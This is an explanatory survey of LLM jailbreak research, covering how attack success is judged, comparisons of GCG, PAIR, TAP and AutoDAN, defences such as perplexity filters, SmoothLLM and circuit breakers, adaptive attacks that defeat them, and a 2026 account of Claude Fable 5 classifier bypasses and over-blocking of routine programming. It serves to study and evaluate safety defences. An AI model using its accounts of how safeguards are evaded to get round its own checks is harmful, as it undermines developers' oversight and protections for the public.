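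*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 69.9 per cent of replies, while a judge model trained for the paper agreed with them on 93.2 per cent. On random harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request, phrase matching was right only 28.2 per cent of the time, so it counted most of them as successful jailbreaks. Changing the permitted length of the reply could also change a success rate by up to 30 per cent, probably because a longer reply has more room for a refusal phrase.

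### Scoring how useful a reply is

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge that measures how much a reply would help the attacker. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computes

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

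where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The rhyme about the bins isn't a refusal, but with the lowest rating on both scales it would still score 0. A reply rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing would score (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63.

To test this judge and others, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies for harmfulness. The next table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of 17 jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

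| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's judge | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Phrase matching was misleading here because it tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher. Souly and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals also make the model's answers worse. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that only the quality of its answers could change. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to lower Dolphin's scores. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

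StrongREJECT's developers have an interest in it performing well, but later work also supports it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods and found that they differed substantially in how well they agreed with people, even though all six used the same underlying model. StrongREJECT was among the best, along with JADES, which splits each request into smaller criteria and scores them separately.

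Good agreement on average may not carry over to every attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model judges can do little better than chance on replies produced under attack, depending on the attack and the target. This can distort a comparison even if the judge is equally accurate on both sides. If the true success rate is $s$, and the judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes but also counts a share $f$ of the failures, the measured rate is

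$$ts + f(1 - s)$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. For one model, the judge flags 90 per cent of the harmful replies ($t = 0.9$) and 30 per cent of the harmless ones ($f = 0.3$), so the measured success rate is 60 per cent. For the other, $t$ is 0.76 and $f$ is 0.16, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. Judge errors can distort a comparison of two attacks on one model in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that nonsensical suffixes may confuse a model into replies that look harmful but aren't, which would inflate the measured success of token searches in particular.

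### GCG under two judges

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured GCG's success on AdvBench and a set of requests for harmful code, both by checking responses for refusal phrases and by having GPT-4o judge them. The table gives the success rates as percentages, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Requests | No refusal phrase | GPT-4o's judgement |
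|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Code | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Code | 80.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | – | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Code | – | 12.3 |

Phrase matching added 17 to 31 percentage points. It did not help on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, because that model rarely uses the listed phrases while reasoning.

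Tan and colleagues found that attack success fell steeply with model size, and conclude that larger models are harder to attack. But their three models come from different developers and were trained differently, so size may not be the reason. Their search was also short, testing 100 candidates in each of 200 steps. That is 20,000 in all, less than a tenth of a standard GCG run, and a longer search might have done better on the largest model. Mazeika and colleagues compared different sizes of the same model and found no link between size and robustness. GCG succeeded on 32.5 per cent of their requests to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 30.0 per cent with 13 billion and 37.5 per cent with 70 billion.

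### Ten tries instead of one

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 per cent of tries. If the tries are independent, all ten will fail with a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, so an attacker who gets ten tries will succeed 89 per cent of the time. With a success rate of $p$ per try and $K$ tries, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each try is independent, an attack with a 20 per cent success rate in a paper that reports single tries will have an 89 per cent success rate in a paper that reports the best of ten.

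The formula assumes that every request is equally hard. If tries succeed 40 per cent of the time on half the requests and never on the other half, the average success rate per try is still 20 per cent, but ten tries produce at least one success on just under 50 per cent of requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as unknown. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the tries have to differ. If the prompt stays the same and the model always picks its most likely next token, all ten tries produce the same reply.

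Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which GCG succeeded on 31 per cent of requests to a Llama 2 model and a rival method on 89 per cent. The rival method left the requests unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks tokens. It collected 392 replies per request and submitted the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, whereas GCG was judged on a single reply. An attack that works on 1 per cent of tries has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

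They then sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its choice of tokens very random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88 per cent, although with a different judge. But some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, aren't really harmful, and the earlier study had reported 31 per cent success from sending each request once, unaltered. The 83 per cent therefore reflects the choice of benchmark more than how easily Llama 2 gives dangerous answers.

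Repeated tries also make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 2 per cent of harmless replies as successes, the chance of at least one false success in 50 harmless replies is 64 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, with no jailbreak and an ordinary degree of randomness. The success rate was 100 per cent when judged by refusal phrases, 50 per cent by their stricter judge and about 42 per cent by one author's informal reading. With a single try, it was 0 per cent by all three of their automatic judges, so repeated tries made a large difference even by the strictest count.

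### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair test would give both attacks the same judge and the same number of tries. Ideally, it would also match their access to the model, queries and computation, but it isn't possible to match all of these. GCG couldn't finish testing the 512 candidates in its first step within PAIR's limit of 90 queries, while PAIR could make far more than 90 queries with GCG's computation. The sensible budget depends on the attacker. Someone with a copy of the weights is mainly limited by computation, while someone using a company's service has to limit queries. *Claudini* could rank token searches on equal computation because they all lower the same loss, but methods that write prompts don't have such a loss to compare.

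The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two readable attacks on Vicuna. One puts the request into a fixed science-fiction template, and the other has the model reword it repeatedly. With one reply for the template and up to 25 for rewording, the template scored 32 per cent and rewording scored 64 per cent. With at most five replies each, the template scored 66 per cent and rewording scored 16 per cent. The second comparison also reduced rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

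### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models, using up to 510 harmful requests, 110 of which included images. Every model generated up to 512 tokens, always picking the most likely next token, and the same judges scored all the attacks. The table shows some of the results for the 400 text-only requests, in per cent. AutoDAN here is the genetic algorithm. The transferred GCG suffixes come from a search on two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models, and the transferred TAP prompts come from a search against GPT-4.

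| Target | GCG | GCG, transferred | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | TAP, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.5 | 19.7 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 65.5 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 53.5 | 51.0 | 59.8 |
| Orca-2-7B | 46.0 | 60.1 | 71.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | – | 38.9 | – | 46.8 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 22.3 | – | 33.0 | 36.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude 1 | – | 12.1 | – | 10.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 |

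Every attack did badly on at least one model, but no model resisted them all. Mazeika and colleagues tested GCG on 18 open-weight models, plus one they had trained to resist it. Across the 18, average success rates were 57 per cent for GCG, 54 for AutoDAN, 51 for TAP and 46 for PAIR. Without the three Llama 2 models, AutoDAN leads with 65 per cent, and GCG gets 62.

Readable prompts did better than suffixes on OpenAI's models, even when both had to transfer, but suffixes did better on Claude 1. The TAP prompts came from a search against another OpenAI model, which may have helped them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Souly and colleagues also found that readable prompts did better on newer models. The best of the 37 jailbreaks they tested were PAIR and a method in which a model rewrites the request to be more persuasive. GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B. However,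 the suffixes had to transfer to GPT-4o from other models, whereas PAIR could attack it directly.

HarmBench used the same requests, reply length and judging for every attack, but the amount of computation varied. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues used Mixtral in place of the closed models that some methods use to write or score prompts, which may have weakened those methods.

### A common limit on improbable text

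These success rates leave out the advantage that readable prompts have against perplexity filters. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, made every attack obey the same limit on improbable text. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. These counts give the probability $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ that token $w_n$ follows token $w_{n-1}$. For every stretch of eight tokens in a prompt, they computed the perplexity

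$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

If each of the seven pairs has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Each attack was changed to consider only prompts with a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that 99.9 per cent of ordinary text meets.

They tested five attacks on ten open-weight models, using 300 HarmBench requests and the same safety instructions in every system prompt. The table gives success rates as percentages. The attacks in every row but the last stay within the limit.

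| Target | GCG | Random search | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 63 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 96 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 91 | 50 | 10 | 27 |
| Vicuna-13B | 60 | 95 | 55 | 32 | 17 |
| Average of all ten | 24 | 82 | 19 | 10 | 13 |
| Average without the limit | 28 | 89 | 22 | 10 | 13 |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that discrete optimisation, meaning search over tokens, clearly outperforms attacks written by language models. The results for random search only partly support this, because the test doesn't separate the effect of the attack's handwritten template from that of the search. GCG, which uses no template, beat PAIR on nine of the ten models, but it had access to their weights.

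The attacks didn't get equal computation either. Boreiko and colleagues measured how many arithmetic operations each one used, but let each use its own stopping rule. PAIR might have done better with a larger budget. They also checked the judge against 2,000 replies they had labelled by hand. It missed 18 per cent of the real successes and counted 4 per cent of the failures as successes, so PAIR's success rates of 2 and 3 per cent on the Llama models could be entirely due to judging errors.

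## Defences, and what attacks on them have shown

One of the simplest defences is to measure how improbable each prompt is and reject those above a threshold, a limit that Boreiko and colleagues also imposed on every attack. Other defences edit the prompt before the model reads it, retrain the model, monitor its activations, or have a second model check prompts and replies. Several of these defences stopped nearly all GCG suffixes in their developers' own tests, but they have done much worse against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind.

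### Perplexity filters

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that accepts a prompt $X$ of $|X|$ tokens only if

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) < T$$

The filter flags strange text, whether or not it is harmful. Its threshold $T$ is the highest value for any AdvBench request, so these harmful requests always pass when nothing is added to them.

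A long prompt can hide a short suffix from this filter. If 180 ordinary tokens average 3 on this measure and a 20-token suffix averages 11, the whole prompt averages only 3.8. A second version of the filter therefore splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and rejects the whole prompt if any chunk is too improbable.

Without a filter, GCG suffixes succeeded on 79 per cent of requests to Vicuna and 96 per cent to Guanaco. At most 1 per cent of the prompts with suffixes passed the simple filter on any of five models, and none passed the chunked filter. Jain and colleagues then let the attacker adapt by adding a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss. At the heaviest penalty with which the attack still worked, nearly every prompt passed the simple filter, but only a fifth passed the chunked one. They concluded that such a filter could be hard to evade even for an attacker who knew exactly how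 it worked.

The filters caught GCG's suffixes mainly because those suffixes were unreadable. Within weeks, Zhu and colleagues' left-to-right search was producing readable suffixes that passed such filters. PAIR and TAP also produce readable prompts.

On average, the simple filter also wrongly flagged 6 per cent of ordinary instructions, and the chunked filter 9 per cent. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to discard, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence, such as a model that paraphrases them.

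### Random edits

GCG tunes every token of a suffix, so small changes tend to break the attack. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that randomly changing 10 per cent of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1 per cent. The paper's defence makes several copies of the whole prompt, changes random characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. A judge marks each reply as a jailbreak or not, and the user receives a reply that matches the majority verdict.

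If each altered copy independently defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the vote among $N$ copies stops it is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the vote succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it succeeds only 37 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single altered copy.

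Robey and colleagues use this formula to guarantee a level of protection, assuming that a suffix fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Their average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10 per cent of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. Nearly every copy defeats the attack if $k$ is 2, but hardly any does if $k$ is 15. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption about $k$, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic version instead.

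In tests, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 98 per cent on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2 to below 1 per cent on both. With the same type of edit, two copies were enough to cut it to 14 per cent on Vicuna and 3 per cent on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the ordinary one. However, with 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on questions about everyday physics fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent, and each question took 20 replies to answer.

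SmoothLLM's typos disrupt readable prompts much less than GCG's. The defence only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. *CCJA* (2025) also found that SmoothLLM stopped GCG but was less effective against coherent prompts. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), fluent attack prompts succeeded on 86 per cent of requests to Llama-3-8B without a defence and on 95 per cent with SmoothLLM. The rate may have risen because the vote makes an attack that works on most copies more reliable. Judging errors may also contribute, since Robey and colleagues noticed that a model often answers a badly garbled prompt by calling it a series of unrelated words, and that some judges count this as a jailbreak.

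### Erasing tokens

Another way to deal with a suffix is to remove it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a procedure called erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit $d$, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure rejects the prompt.

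The procedure is guaranteed to reject a harmful request $P$ followed by a suffix of at most $d$ tokens, provided the filter recognises $P$ as harmful. One of the shortened versions is exactly $P$, so the guarantee holds whatever algorithm produced the suffix. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered 92 per cent of AdvBench requests for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and the procedure accepted 97 per cent of safe prompts. It can wrongly reject a safe prompt that looks harmful once its ending is removed, as might happen with "How do I kill a process in Linux?"

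The guarantee doesn't apply to requests that the filter misses even without a suffix, or to suffixes longer than $d$. It also doesn't help against an attacker who rewrites the request, because deleting tokens from a story written by PAIR won't recover the original question. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six defences that work on the prompt, uses the term "locality" for the underlying premise that the hostile text sits in one stretch whose removal leaves a recognisable harmful request.

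Kumar and colleagues extended the guarantee to tokens inserted elsewhere, but the number of checks grows quickly. For a 40-token prompt and a limit of 20 added tokens, a suffix takes 21 checks, a single block inserted anywhere takes up to about 800, and tokens scattered throughout the prompt would take roughly 600 billion. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without a guarantee. One, which checks a random 30 per cent of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90 per cent of GCG attacks. Another uses gradients to decide which tokens to erase, much as GCG uses them to decide which to insert.

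### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data and teaches the model to respond correctly to them. For image classifiers, this works well only if developers generate new attacks against the current model throughout training. This is practical for images because one to five gradient computations can produce an attack. GCG requires five or six orders of magnitude more computation, and Jain and colleagues found that the methods used for images did not transfer directly to language models.

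Mazeika and colleagues, who built HarmBench, reduced the computation needed for adversarial training with a method called R2D2, which keeps a pool of GCG suffixes and updates them during training. The resulting model resisted GCG much better than it resisted PAIR and TAP, whose prompts look nothing like those suffixes.

Other developers train models on attacks generated beforehand. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, for example, were trained this way to resist prompt injections. In a standard test with a fixed set of injections, attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded only 2 per cent of the time.

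### Defences inside the model

Circuit breakers also change the model by training, but the training targets its activations. It diverts those that would lead to harmful output before they produce it, so it shouldn't matter which prompt caused them. Ordinary GCG rarely succeeds against this defence, but Geisler and colleagues' reward-based search and Huang and colleagues' suffixes succeeded far more often.

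JBShield leaves the model unchanged and checks its activations for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak attempt. It flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers tested it against a version of GCG designed to manipulate both signals, and reported a success rate of 0 per cent on Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) introduced a stronger adaptive version of GCG, which succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time on average across five configurations of the detector, and 53.4 per cent at most. A low success rate in an adaptive test can therefore result from a weak attack rather than a robust defence.

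Derya and Sunar then built a detector of their own. It measures the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt, and checks how unusual they are compared with those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a vector $x$ is

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the comparison group and $\Sigma$ describes how its numbers vary together. If two uncorrelated numbers are both 0.3 above average, and their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, they count as 3 and 0.6 standard deviations, for a distance of about 3.1. A suffix that suppresses refusal at one layer tends to leave an odd combination across layers.

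Their best adaptive attack on this detector succeeded 7 per cent of the time and took 13 times as much computation. That is a good result, but JBShield's developers had also attacked their own defence and never succeeded.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences from several research groups and companies, using the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. The four kinds of attack were a gradient-based token search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites prompts, and manual attacks by people. The table shows the success rates of their automated attacks on 11 of the defences.

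| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Evolutionary search | over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside material | Evolutionary search | over 95 |
| RPO | Adds optimised text to the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| RPO | Adds optimised text to the prompt | Gradient search | 96 |
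| Circuit breakers | Training that acts on activations | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| StruQ | Training on prepared attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training on prepared attacks | Evolutionary search | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers | Evolutionary search | over 90 |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | Evolutionary search | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request | Evolutionary search | 76 |

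MELON runs the model with and without the user's request and compares the actions it takes. If the same actions appear in both runs, they probably come from an injection. Attackers who didn't know about this check succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and those who did succeeded 95 per cent of the time. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the key. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

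The defences can't be ranked by these rates, because each test followed the original developers' procedure, and the procedures differ. The rates do show that testing a defence against a fixed set of old attacks reveals little about it. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 per cent of the injections in a standard collection.

RPO is the only defence for which Nasr and colleagues report both a gradient attack and another automated attack, and the two did almost equally well. RPO itself uses a gradient search to find text that makes the model refuse. They didn't report a gradient attack on the other defences, so the table isn't evidence that one would have failed. They call gradient attacks "still unreliable" based on wider experience with slow searches that need a lot of tuning.

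Human attackers did best. More than 500 people took part in an online competition and found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every case, and the evolutionary search succeeded in 69 per cent. A case counted as a success for the participants if any of them solved it, so the figures don't compare one person with one run of the search. However, the participants had only limited information about the systems they were attacking.

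The amount of computation an attack needs hardly figures in these results. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty, and don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, had argued that a defence is valuable if it makes attacks require much more computation. By that standard, the 13-fold increase that Derya and Sunar measured is worth having. Which view is right depends on the harm. Making attacks harder helps a company a lot if it wants to stop casual abuse, but someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one success.

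### Gradient attacks as a minimum test

Five months later, *Claudini* made a stronger case for gradients. It argues that claims of robustness for any new defence aren't credible unless the defence withstands attack algorithms written by AI agents. Its main evidence is the agents' perfect score on Meta-SecAlign and suffixes that got up to 80 per cent of new requests about weapons past a safety classifier, compared with 48 per cent for the best earlier method.

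The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues called the searches available in 2025 unreliable, and the agents have since improved on those searches. Automated attacks can also serve as a minimum test without being the best test, and Nasr and colleagues themselves say that surviving them is necessary for a defence but not sufficient. For example, a perplexity filter might well pass a test that consisted only of unreadable suffixes, but PAIR would still get through.

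The agents' algorithms need the model's weights, so a developer can run them on its own closed model but an outside tester usually can't. The attack on Meta-SecAlign also wasn't adaptive in the usual sense, since the agents had developed the algorithms on other models for another task. It shows that a strong general search can break that defence, but not that agents can study an unfamiliar defence and find its weak point. An earlier benchmark that *Claudini* cites tested agents on something closer to that, using defences for image classifiers. The best agents succeeded on 75 per cent of the practice exercises but only 21 per cent of the real defences.

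### How institutes test deployed models

Jain and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can train its refusals away. This is an easier way to get harmful output from an open-weight model than searching for a suffix, so token search on these models is most useful for testing a defence or finding a string that might transfer to a closed model.

Testers of closed models often measure how long a skilled person needs to find a jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models with most of the leading developers. His team needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Even so, the team had broken every model it had tried.

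The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours and one for other harmful requests about ten minutes, because developers put most of their effort into a few dangerous areas. This helps explain why a model can look robust in its system card, the report its developer publishes at release, and still produce toxic text for users within days. The time also varies by developer, from about 30 minutes to five hours for recent models.

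Davies credits the progress to this targeted work, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a competition run with Gray Swan, a model's score on a science benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. He calls time a rough measure. Teams get faster as they break more models, and once someone publishes a method, the next attacker needs only minutes. He didn't break the figures down by technique, so it's unclear how much of the work was token search and how much was writing prompts.

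### The Fable 5 bypasses of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with separate classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and replies. If a classifier blocks a request, an older, less capable model answers instead. Before the release, governments, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The statement doesn't list their methods, so it is unclear whether they used token search as well as written prompts.

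Two people or groups soon reported bypasses using written prompts. The first was a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes the technique as prompting with several agents. Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. It conceded that people can talk nearly every model out of a refusal, but said Pliny hadn't bypassed the classifiers.

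The second bypass had larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The researchers used no optimised string. According to Kate Moussouris, a security expert quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 refused their first request, so they made a different one in a few words of plain English and then turned the output into test scripts by hand.

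Moussouris and Anthropic both thought the reaction excessive. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure covers one known technique, so it is the result of a static test of the kind Nasr and colleagues warn about. By 30 June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though Anthropic expects some to turn up eventually.

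The classifiers are strong partly because they block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may get only an answer that the classifier would have blocked out of caution, and that answer is still far from dangerous. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and the new classifier made the model interrupt routine programming more often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

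The dispute over Amazon's findings was largely about how serious they were, and developers had no common way to judge this. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates hacking-related jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A transferable suffix posted online would rate as more serious on the last two criteria, since anyone could copy and paste it. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere scores 0, whether a person wrote it or an algorithm found it.
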